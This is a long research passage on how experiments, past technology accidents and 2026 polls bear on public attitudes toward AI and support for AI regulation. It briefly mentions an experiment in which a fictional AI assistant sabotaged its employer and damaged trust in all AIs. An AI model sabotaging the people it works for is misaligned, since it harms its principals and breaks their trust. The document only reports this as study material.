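Unlike surveys of users, experiments can assign contact with AI at random. Researchers have done this with a half-hour session and a small paid job. They have also randomly varied what people read about AI's benefits and who endorses it. Employers and schools do similar things on a larger scale, over several years.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

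For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had 1,041 working-age British adults do three office tasks in July 2023. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone had a ChatGPT account, but 23 percent never used it and only 30 percent used it at least once a week.

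The ChatGPT group was no more likely than the others to expect AI, or a person better with technology, to take their job. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both for people like them and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that government should limit some forms of it. Haslberger and colleagues had expected the group to become more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

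The third prediction, that people who had used ChatGPT would favor more progressive social policy, was correct. These participants gave more support to government training for anyone who wants new skills, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to benefit from AI still want the state to help those who won't, though this explanation was not preregistered. The shift to the left may also come from the order of the questions, because someone who has just endorsed a larger role for government may feel they should call themselves left-wing.

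This is the best evidence so far that using AI can reduce worry about it, including worry about catastrophic risk. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with groups this size, the margin of error for a difference is about six points. The true effects on the last two questions could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. The researchers designed the tasks to show what AI can do, and most people who used ChatGPT rated it useful. The effect might be different for people who have worse experiences, such as a worker whose AI tool invents a legal citation.

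The effect may not last, either. In Annenberg's summer survey, Americans who used AI many times a month were only 8 points less likely than non-users to say government had done too little to regulate it. A single session in Britain moved opinion on government limits by about as much. If each session had a lasting effect of that size, regular users would differ from non-users much more than they do. However, the two surveys used different questions in different countries.

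### An algorithm as boss

AI can also make decisions about workers instead of helping them. In February 2023, researchers studied this with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They asked them whether government should use algorithms instead of officials to decide, for example, where police patrol, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. They also offered the workers another job and described two versions of it, a dull one for $1 and a more flattering one for $3.

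Three days later, the workers learned which version they had. The researchers randomly varied whether a worker got the better job and whether the message attributed the decision to an algorithm or to a staff member called Daniel or Danielle. The work was in fact the same in both versions. Four to seven days after that, what appeared to be a different employer asked the workers about government algorithms again. Of the 2,375 people the researchers had invited, 1,502 completed this last survey.

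Workers with an algorithm as boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than workers with a human boss. Yet they supported the use of algorithms in government just as much, even if the algorithm had denied them the better job. Of these workers, 73 percent correctly recalled that the employer's algorithm had made the decision, and one complained, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes. It's not my fault."

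One explanation is that people keep their experiences at work separate from their views on policy unless a journalist or politician connects the two. If so, an employer that introduces AI may change what its staff think of that tool and little else. This result seems to conflict with the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, in which one misbehaving AI damaged the reputation of all AIs. But their fictional assistant sabotaged its employer, while this algorithm only made an unwelcome decision. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that involuntary exposure raises worry, because the workers had no say in who judged them and their opposition to government algorithms didn't grow.

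### Favorable and unfavorable information

In another experiment within the paid work, each worker read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Workers were randomly assigned comments that were mostly about AI's benefits (such as decisions unaffected by fatigue), mostly about its dangers (such as racial discrimination), or about fashion. The comments changed opinions, and the change lasted for days. Compared with the fashion group, people who had read about the benefits were 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read about the dangers were 8 points less likely.

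Favorable comments persuaded both workers who had been skeptical of government algorithms and those who had liked them. Unfavorable comments had little effect on the skeptics. Neither kind changed opinions much on parole and other decisions that punish individuals, where opposition was strongest at the start. Overall, favorable comments had a larger effect than unfavorable ones, whereas the mock article on AI's risks moved people two to three times as much as the one on its benefits. The results may differ because most of the workers opposed government algorithms to begin with, which left more room for their opinion to improve.

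In an experiment in spring 2024, Americans trusted advances in AI less than other scientific advances. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 people three short texts each. Half read about AI systems that write text, detect cervical cancer and act as romantic partners. The other half read about research on how babies learn language, a treatment for ovarian cancer and the brain chemistry of love. Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating. Nearly all of the gap in medicine came from women, as men trusted the AI about as much as the cancer treatment.

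Everyone in this experiment read good news, so it can't show whether news about AI raises or lowers trust. The texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. The gap in trust was large for dating, probably in part because trusting a chatbot as a partner means relying on a product, which asks more of a reader than trusting a finding about brain chemistry. Nikolova and Angrisani did not ask about regulation.

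Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favorable text about AI, an unfavorable one or nothing. The favorable text said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. The unfavorable one said adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the difference from the group that read nothing.

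| Opinion | Favorable text | Unfavorable text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 (weak evidence) |

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that favorable messages lower support for regulation, but their evidence is thin. Support clearly fell only among people whose text cited a news article, by 6 points. In both directions, opinion on regulation moved about a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment did. Average support for stricter rules was 41.7 among people who read nothing and about 37 among those who read the favorable text, which is still well on the side of more regulation. The survey question was about environmental rules,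 and people may feel differently about safety testing.

The unfavorable text was only about energy, but it made people more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity. The favorable text had no clear effect on their views about this.

### Who vouches for AI

The best experiment on source cues for AI comes from medicine. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI diagnoses from a photograph. Each person chose between two imaginary visits six times. The researchers picked the features of each visit at random, so they could calculate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

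| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in chance of being chosen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
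| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

All three endorsements made people favor the medical AI more, and ratings of trust followed much the same pattern. The local hospital, the endorser most like an ordinary employer or school, had the smallest effect. Endorsement may matter more in practice than in this experiment, because real patients seldom know how accurate an AI is and have to rely on whoever recommends it. Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results show which medical AI people prefer but not whether they would rather have none.

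Patients also seem to trust an AI system more when their clinical team endorses it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of research on trust in medical AI, cites three studies that found this.

The evidence on employers comes from interviews, not experiments. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) examines an AI tool that answers employees' questions about human resources. Some employees trusted its answers because it was an internal company system, and one thought colleagues were trusting AI too much for this reason. But employees quickly stopped using the tool after it gave wrong or irrelevant answers. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies whether an employer or teacher recommends AI and then measures general concern about AI.

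Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether their texts cited a scientific study or a news article. However, the two versions differed by only a few words, and neither named a person readers might know. A speaker's identity probably matters more when people already have an opinion of the speaker. In Engagious's focus groups, for example, warnings from the heads of AI companies convinced liberals but not conservatives.

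When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, one in five said nobody. Respondents who did trust someone chose AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. People may say they trust scientists and still react the same way whether a claim comes from a scientist or a reporter, so an experiment is a better way to measure how much the source affects them.

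In his first encyclical, released in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV asked AI developers to work for the common good instead of profit (Associated Press, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, 2026). No one seems to have tested the encyclical's effect on public opinion. A simple experiment would attribute the same call for AI regulation to the pope, a scientist, an AI executive or nobody, and compare how Catholics and other people respond.

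News also affects the people who endorse AI. In another experiment, researchers showed videos about AI to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video on AI replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI or advocate for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A video on productivity had no clear effect on average, though it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to advocate for it. News of harm may affect workers twice, first when they read it and again if it makes their managers less enthusiastic. That would make it harder to separate the effect of vivid incidents from that of institutional endorsement.

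### Liking a tool and wanting it unregulated

Most of the evidence suggests that people can enjoy using AI and still want it regulated. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports a survey of 3,524 American adults in which the benefits people expected from AI influenced their opinion of its use but not of its governance. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trust in technology firms had no clear relationship with support for regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more likely to support regulation.

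Those surveys only report correlations, but a large experiment had similar results. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either an invented political statement about AI and automation or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points, a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and one that gave both sides raised it by 4.0. When people chose particular policies, all three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, though the evidence for that is borderline.

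About three in five people who read the optimistic statement, that AI would bring new jobs and higher productivity, still wanted politicians to act. Some may have wanted politicians to promote AI, since "intervention" covers that too. The effect of the balanced statement matters more for institutions, because a careful employer is likely to mention both risks and benefits when it introduces AI. Such an endorsement could increase demand for rules.

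The ChatGPT experiment is the main evidence on the other side, since people who used the tool became less likely to want government limits. This may be partly because Haslberger and colleagues asked about limits on the *use* of AI, which someone who has just found it helpful may see as a threat to their own access. Mandatory testing and liability rules burden the company first, so a satisfied user has less reason to object to them. No experiment appears to have asked users about both kinds of rule.

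Personal relevance is another possible explanation. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Seeing AI do one's own work may change views on regulation more than general praise or criticism does. If so, adoption by employers could matter more than advertising, because it shows people AI doing their own tasks every day.

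Endorsement can also depend on regulation. In the experiment on rashes, FDA approval, which is a form of regulation, made people more willing to choose an AI. A hospital that tells patients about an outside check makes them more comfortable with AI, and also gives them a reason to want the check to continue.

### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment found so far randomizes whether a school or employer adopts AI and then measures views on AI risk. Two workplace studies come close. One of them, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), randomly assigned 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. either to learn to treat Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, as a "thought partner" or to receive ordinary training. It measured how beliefs changed over the session, but both groups had Copilot, so the study can't show the effect of introducing it.

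*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a trial that did randomize access. Microsoft and 66 large firms gave Copilot to half of 7,137 workers for six months and measured how their work changed. If the researchers had also asked every worker Pew's question about concern and excitement, the trial could have detected an effect of

√(16 / 3,568) ≈ 0.07 SD

or about three points on a question that divides people evenly. The control group could use ChatGPT on their own, so even this would have measured the effect of easier access to AI, not of AI compared with none.

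A better study could start with a company that has too few AI licenses for all its staff and assigns them by lottery. Because employees may tell their employer what it wants to hear, an outside pollster would survey everyone before the lottery, six months later and a year later. Each survey would ask the same questions about general concern, fear of losing control of AI, and support for mandatory testing. In a small version of this design, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers randomly gave people different AI tools for online discussions and asked before and after whether AI should be regulated.

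A lottery for licenses measures the effect of access to an AI tool, but not the effect of the employer's approval. To measure the two separately, the company could hold a second lottery to send a message from management recommending AI to half the people with the tool and half of those without it. But colleagues talk, so a message to half an office would soon reach the other half. The researchers would have to assign whole offices or schools to get the message or not.

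Assigning whole schools requires more people, because students at the same school tend to have similar opinions. If researchers survey *m* students in each school, and *ρ* measures how alike their answers are (0 if no more alike than strangers', 1 if identical), the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 50 students per school and *ρ* = 0.02, the factor is about 2. Detecting a five-point change in the share of students who are worried would take about 1,600 students in each group if researchers assigned students individually, and about 3,200, or 64 schools, in each group if they assigned whole schools. A state that can't afford AI tools for every school at once could reach that number by randomly choosing which schools get them first.

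The same study could test whether normalization weakens the effect of vivid incidents. In the final survey, researchers would give a random half of each group a factual account of an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If normalization weakens the effect, people who had used AI for a year should react less than those who hadn't. With as many workers as the Copilot trial, the researchers could detect a difference of about 0.13 SD between the two groups' reactions. The mock article on AI's risks had an effect of roughly 0.4 SD, so they could tell whether a year of routine use reduces an effect of that size by a third or more.

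## How opinion moved after accidents with earlier technologies

Polling on AI is too recent to show how a public reaction changes over ten years. Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power since the 1970s and about gun laws since 1990, and those years included three famous reactor accidents and many mass shootings. The records on self-driving cars and phones in schools are shorter, but these cases are closer to AI. Self-driving cars are a form of AI, and many schools relaxed their phone rules before tightening them again.

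### American opinion after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but almost every American heard about it. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following months. In Harris polls, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterward. The lead was back to 19 points in August, then disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980 it had only partly recovered, to 12 points. The autumn dip happened without a new accident, so renewed news coverage may be enough to revive a reaction.

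Answers to other questions hardly changed. In October 1978, 64 percent of Americans thought nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, and 67 percent thought so the week after the accident. Resources suggests that the accident was ambiguous. People who already liked nuclear power noticed that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while people who disliked it thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

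Polls far apart in time can make an accident look more influential than it was. Gallup found that 45 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60 percent in April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident. But Harris had already found 56 percent opposed in October 1978, and when CBS News and the New York Times repeated Harris's question shortly after the accident, they found almost no change. Most of the 15-point rise therefore probably came before the accident. Pew's 14-point jump in concern about AI calls for the same caution because it also took place between two widely spaced polls.

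In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and that June Gallup found that opposition to a local nuclear plant had reached 73 percent. Gallup also asked whether the country should cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place. Agreement rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, fell to 55 percent in 1980, and returned to 66 percent after Chernobyl.

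Researchers disagree about how much Chernobyl contributed to the long-term change in opinion, and the sociologist Eugene Rosa seems to have given two answers. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he argued that Three Mile Island made a supportive public ambivalent and that Chernobyl turned ambivalence into firm opposition. In a March 1999 poll, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favored it. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls showed that opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If the second account is right, people's fear of a technology's military use spread to its civilian use without any civilian accident.

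Orders for new American reactors stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, which is usually said to have ended reactor construction there. Rosa notes that nobody had ordered a new reactor in the United States since 1978, the year before the accident. The accident may have prolonged the halt.

### Why Fukushima changed Germany more than America or Britain

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe*, compared reactions to the three accidents using four decades of polls. They scored each country's opinion as

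acceptance = % in favor / (% in favor + % opposed)

which leaves out people without a view. The median country's score fell by 0.11 after Three Mile Island, 0.33 after Chernobyl and 0.17 after Fukushima. A fall of 0.17 would turn a 60–40 majority in favor into a 57–43 majority against. These are changes from one year to the next, and the set of countries differs for each accident, so the figures are better for ranking the accidents than for measuring them exactly.

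Americans reacted immediately to the Fukushima accident, but the reaction had mostly faded a year later. A few days after the accident, seven in ten told Gallup they had become more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the United States. In Live Science's *Fukushima Disaster Chilled Opinions on Nuclear Power*, Yale researchers report that support for new plants was 6 points lower in May 2011 than in 2010. But Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) found 57 percent in favor of nuclear power, the same as just before the accident. Bauer and colleagues report that people asked afterward overestimate how much their opinion has changed. A poll in which most people say an AI incident made them more worried is therefore poor evidence that it did.

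American opinion of nuclear power moved much further in years without an accident. Support fell from 57 percent in 2012 to 44 percent in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap and nuclear power seemed less necessary. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support was back at 61 percent in March 2025 and suggests that inflation may have helped.

Before the Fukushima accident, Wouter Poortinga of Cardiff University and his colleagues had described the British as reluctantly accepting nuclear power, partly to help combat climate change, and had predicted that another major accident anywhere would change support dramatically. But PoliticsHome's *Where was the ‘Fukushima effect’?* reports that opposition in Britain fell after the accident, while support in Japan collapsed. One possible reason for a lack of change, listed in Poortinga's (2014) slides on the research,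 is that people attributed the disaster to conditions in Japan, such as the tsunami.

Germany reacted quite differently. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used online surveys in which people rated nuclear power from −5 (shut every plant immediately) to +5 (build more). The table shows average ratings among supporters of the main governing party, the conservative CDU/CSU, and of two opposition parties.

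| Group | June–July 2010 | March 2011, after the accident | Aug.–Sept. 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU supporters | +1.46 | −1.34 | −1.03 |
| Social Democrat supporters | −1.95 | −3.06 | −2.71 |
| Green supporters | −3.10 | −3.88 | −3.52 |
| People with no party | −0.62 | −2.16 | −1.57 |
| Everyone | −1.02 | −2.24 | −2.08 |

The overall drop was about 0.4 SD, roughly as large as the immediate effect of the mock news article on AI's risks, and most of the drop remained five months later. The accident may not account for all of it, because ratings had been falling since 2009 and the government had decided in October 2010 to keep reactors running longer.

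Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had favored nuclear energy, ordered the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors to shut down pending a safety review, and on March 26 more than 200,000 people joined an anti-nuclear demonstration (EESI 2011). The government then announced that Germany would give up nuclear power by 2022.

Germany was able to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima partly because it had already passed a phase-out law in 2001, so the government had a plan to return to. Many people also wanted a phase-out before the accident. A FORSA survey for the Federal Environment Ministry found 66 percent in favor of keeping or speeding up the phase-out, up from 62 percent in 2006. For these reasons, a University of Texas post (2014) argues that Fukushima only hastened a policy voters already supported.

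Party competition also mattered. The Greens had long opposed nuclear power and could take votes from the CDU/CSU as CDU/CSU supporters turned against it. Meyer and Schoen estimate that 9 to 14 percent of the CDU/CSU's core supporters would have deserted it if it had kept its old position. The change won over few of the government's opponents, most of whom did not believe it was sincere, but the parties no longer competed over the issue. In the United States, at least half of each party's supporters still favored nuclear power in 2012, so neither party had much to gain by opposing it.

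It's hard to tell how much of the change among CDU/CSU supporters came from the accident and how much from their leaders. The March interviews began on the 14th, after three days of news that included the government's first reactions. Zaller would expect loyal supporters to follow their party's change of position, and CDU/CSU supporters moved back toward their old view less than people with no party affiliation did.

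German opinion eventually reversed too. In a 2016 poll for a green power company, 70 percent still thought the phase-out was right (Clean Energy Wire, *Majority of Germans still in favour of nuclear phase-out*, 2016). After Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened Germany's energy supply, 53 percent wanted the remaining plants to stay open for the time being, according to DW's *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (2022). Only a third thought it right to close the last three in April 2023, according to Lokmat Times (2023), but the government closed them anyway. The policy outlasted its public support, as Downs predicted for programs that governments create when public interest peaks.

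### Gun laws after mass shootings

Gallup has asked Americans since 1990 whether the laws on selling firearms should be stricter. Gallup's *Diminished Majority Supports Stricter Gun Laws In U.S.* reports that support typically rises after prominent mass shootings and falls as memories of them fade. In October 2021, 52 percent wanted stricter laws. In May 2022, gunmen killed 10 people at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and in June support was 66 percent. By October it was 57 percent, so support had lost nine of the 14 points it gained, despite more shootings in between.

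Fading memory may not be the only reason for the October figure. Congress passed a gun law in June with votes from both parties, and some people may have stopped asking for stricter laws because they had just gotten one. Gallup's question doesn't separate people who lost interest from people who were satisfied.

Not much of the increase seems to have lasted. *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 56 percent want stricter laws, four points above the figure before the Buffalo and Uvalde shootings. The margin of error for that difference is nearly six points, so opinion may not have changed. A record 15 percent now want looser laws, according to *Gallup* (2026), an article by the news site FingerLakes1.com. The largest change in the series was a fall in support from 78 percent in 1990, when crime was near its peak, to 43 percent in 2011, and it had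 nothing to do with any one shooting.

Studies that interview the same people repeatedly cast doubt on even the short-lived rises. Rogowski and Tucker (2019), in *Critical Events and Attitude Change*, followed a national panel before and after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. They found no increase in support for gun control in any political or demographic group. They suggest that when politicians are sharply divided on an issue, people interpret events to fit what they already believe.

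How far people live from a mass shooting may explain some of the disagreement among studies. *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* found that people who live near one become more supportive of stricter laws whatever their party, especially if the shooting is recent, large, or one of several. National averages can hide this effect because few people live near any given shooting. Baxter-King's review of the research describes mixed results even among studies that use the same data, and notes that mass shootings have not systematically led to stricter laws.

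### Self-driving cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In regular surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle was 78 percent in early 2017, 63 percent late that year and 73 percent in spring 2018, after the crash. A year after the crash it was still 71 percent. The rise lasted longer than those after mass shootings, but it only brought fear back near its early 2017 level.

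Fear of driverless cars did not rise after the next well-known injury. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information. In AAA's next survey, 66 percent of drivers were afraid, compared with 68 percent at the start of 2023. The share had risen by 13 points in the year before the injury.

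The market research company J.D. Power has found that people who have ridden in driverless taxis are much more confident in them than people who have not. But nervous people seldom order one, so the gap may reflect who chooses to ride rather than the effect of riding. Comparisons between AI users and non-users have the same weakness. Offering free rides by lottery would avoid this self-selection.

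Regulators responded to Cruise much more strongly than the public did. Cruise's business never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. One company's misconduct did not close the industry, although the experiments on spillover might have suggested that every driverless car would suffer.

### Phones in schools

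Schools approved of phones first and restricted them later. According to federal statistics, the share of American public schools that prohibited non-academic use of phones fell from 91 percent in 2009–10 to 66 percent in 2015–16. New York City lifted its ban in 2015, partly so that parents could reach their children. Around the same time, schools were buying many tablets, and Los Angeles planned to give every student an iPad before it abandoned the project.

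The direction then changed, and by 2019–20, 77 percent of schools prohibited non-academic phone use. Florida passed a statewide law in 2023, and more than half of the states had passed laws or adopted policies by the end of 2025. Pew found that support among adults for banning phones during middle and high school classes rose from 68 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025.

No single death or accident explains the reversal. Teachers complained of distraction for years, and researchers argued over whether phones were harming teenagers' mental health. Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) brought the worry to a wide audience when many politicians in both parties were looking for a response. About nine in ten American adults own a smartphone, so routine use of a technology doesn't stop people from supporting limits on it. Routine use may even have helped the limits pass, because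 parents and teachers could judge the distraction from their own experience.

### When a shift lasts

In these cases, shocks usually moved opinion by 5 to 15 points, and much of the change disappeared within a year. Four conditions could make a shift last longer.

Repetition is the least reliable of these factors. Baxter-King counts 8.4 mass shootings a year from 2014 to 2023, nearly five more a year than in the previous decade, but national support for stricter gun laws has not risen with the number of shootings. However, Bauer and colleagues found that countries that reacted strongly to Chernobyl also reacted strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. They attribute this to cultural memory, in which the earlier accident shapes how people interpret the later one. The result comes from only 11 countries, and Italy, which reacted most strongly to both accidents, may account for much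 of the correlation.

A policy made law while attention is high lasts even if public opinion changes. Germany closed its reactors although a majority opposed it, and the American gun law of June 2022 stayed in force after support for stricter laws fell. But passing a law can reduce demand for further rules, so supporters of AI regulation might do better to wait for a strong bill than to accept a weak one. Waiting is also risky, since most of the increase in support for stricter gun laws after the Uvalde shooting had disappeared by October.

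Organized advocates give alarmed people a movement or party to support. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a party that had grown out of it. The American movement gained little from Three Mile Island. Three months after the accident, the share of the public that sympathized with the movement was 4 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

Party agreement seems to matter most for opinion itself. After Fukushima, the main German parties came to agree on nuclear power, so few prominent politicians urged voters to return to their old view. American politicians disagree about guns, and support for stricter laws soon falls back after a shooting. Phone limits spread quickly in states run by either party. But Germany had all four conditions, so its experience can't show which were necessary.

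Higher prices can reverse a shift in opinion that meets all four conditions. Many Germans changed their minds about nuclear power when energy became expensive and scarce. Support for strict AI rules could also weaken if they came to seem costly to workers or businesses, even if nobody had decided that AI was safe.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Among earlier technologies, nuclear power has the longest record and is the closest parallel to catastrophic AI risk. But most people never operate a reactor, whereas half of American adults use chatbots and can weigh news of an accident against their own experience. Governments can also count reactors and shut down seven of them within days, but anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it. Reactors change little between accidents, while the AI in the next incident may be far more capable than the AI in the last one.

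Data centers are the part of AI most like a nuclear plant. Both are large buildings with neighbors, and opposition to both is strongest when people are asked about their own area. In March 2026, 53 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup, 2026), and that summer Annenberg found that 61 percent opposed a data center nearby. Opinion on data centers may therefore follow the history of opinion on nuclear power more closely than opinion on chatbots does.

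The public response to shootings is a poor guide to how people will respond to AI incidents, because Americans have argued about guns for generations and most already know which side they are on. Opinions about AI are newer and less tied to party, so an incident might change more minds. But the facts of an AI incident are also easier to contest, whereas nobody disputes that the gun caused the death in a shooting. Navigator's 2026 figures suggest that the parties have begun to move apart on AI. If that continues, the response to shootings will become a better guide.

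Self-driving cars are AI, but their crashes happen at a known place and time, and investigators can examine the vehicle. Regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for deaths linked to chatbots, so alarm about them is harder to confirm or correct with evidence. A city can also suspend a self-driving taxi service without most voters losing anything.

School phone limits have this advantage too. They apply only to children, at school, for part of the day, and adults who support them keep their own phones. Schools could also restrict chatbots, and the phone case suggests they might, even after years of encouraging students to use them. Employers are unlikely to follow, because they adopt AI to save money and their staff have less say than parents do in schools. Limits on what AI companies may build would reach much further, and none of these cases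 shows how the public would react once they took effect.

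## How firm public support for AI regulation is

People's reaction to real limits on AI companies would depend partly on how firmly they support regulation now. Even a large majority may support it only weakly. People may agree with a rule when a pollster describes it but care more about other issues, change their minds when they hear its downsides, or drop their support when their party's leaders turn against it. Pollsters tested most of these possibilities in 2026.

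### How many people want rules, and how strongly

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 91 percent of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74 percent who thought it very important. In Verasight's June survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent supported making companies publish their safety-test results, 89 percent supported independent review before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system. In October, a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people found that 76 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll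 wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

Few people strongly oppose these measures. In Verasight's June poll, 55 percent strongly supported publishing test results and 3 percent strongly opposed it, while 45 percent strongly supported blocking risky systems and 6 percent strongly opposed it. In a May Fox News poll of registered voters, 40 percent called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

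People who vote are more likely than people who don't to want "significant" AI regulation. In Verasight's April survey, *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 59 percent of people who had voted in the 2024 general election wanted it, compared with 50 percent of those who had not. Among primary voters, the share was 71 percent. Age probably explains some of this, since primary voters tend to be older and older people see more urgency. In the Fox News poll, 84 percent of voters aged 65 and over called regulation urgent, compared with 69 percent of those under 30. Yet adults under 30 were the most worried age group in Pew's 2026 survey. They may doubt that regulation would do much about their main worry, which seems to be jobs.

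People agree much less about who should be in charge. When Verasight asked in June who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the company and 35 percent weren't sure. In April, 43 percent said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 28 percent said the government and 26 percent said an independent body. These answers are compatible, since people also expect carmakers to build safe cars and the government to check. But a bill has to give somebody the power to decide, and many people don't yet know who that should be.

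### What AI counted for in the November 2026 elections

The November 3 midterms were the first national test of whether AI influences votes. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a polling newsletter, collected several surveys of voters. The last row of the table comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose chief executive described its post-election results at a webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

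| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll | 56% |
| AI data centers were crucial to the vote | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| Candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot.ai, half the sample | 57% |
| Same answer, after a first question on whether they had any influence at all | TrueDot.ai, other half | 33% |
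| Data centers were the most important issue | TrueDot.ai | 3% |
| AI was what drove the vote | Cygnal | 1% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai poll, but its two halves can still be compared to measure the effect of wording because TrueDot split the 1,952 registered voters at random. The margin of error for the difference between the halves is about four points, so the 24-point gap is an effect of wording. People asked how much an issue mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little. Asking first whether it mattered at all makes "no" easier to say, though some people may also say "no" to finish the survey faster. The true share is probably between 33 and 57 percent.

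Even the higher figures are low compared with those for other issues. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Cygnal's 1 percent is also less surprising given Navigator's October finding that 21 percent of voters put AI among their five priorities for the president and Congress, since many people can rank an issue fourth or fifth without it ever deciding their vote.

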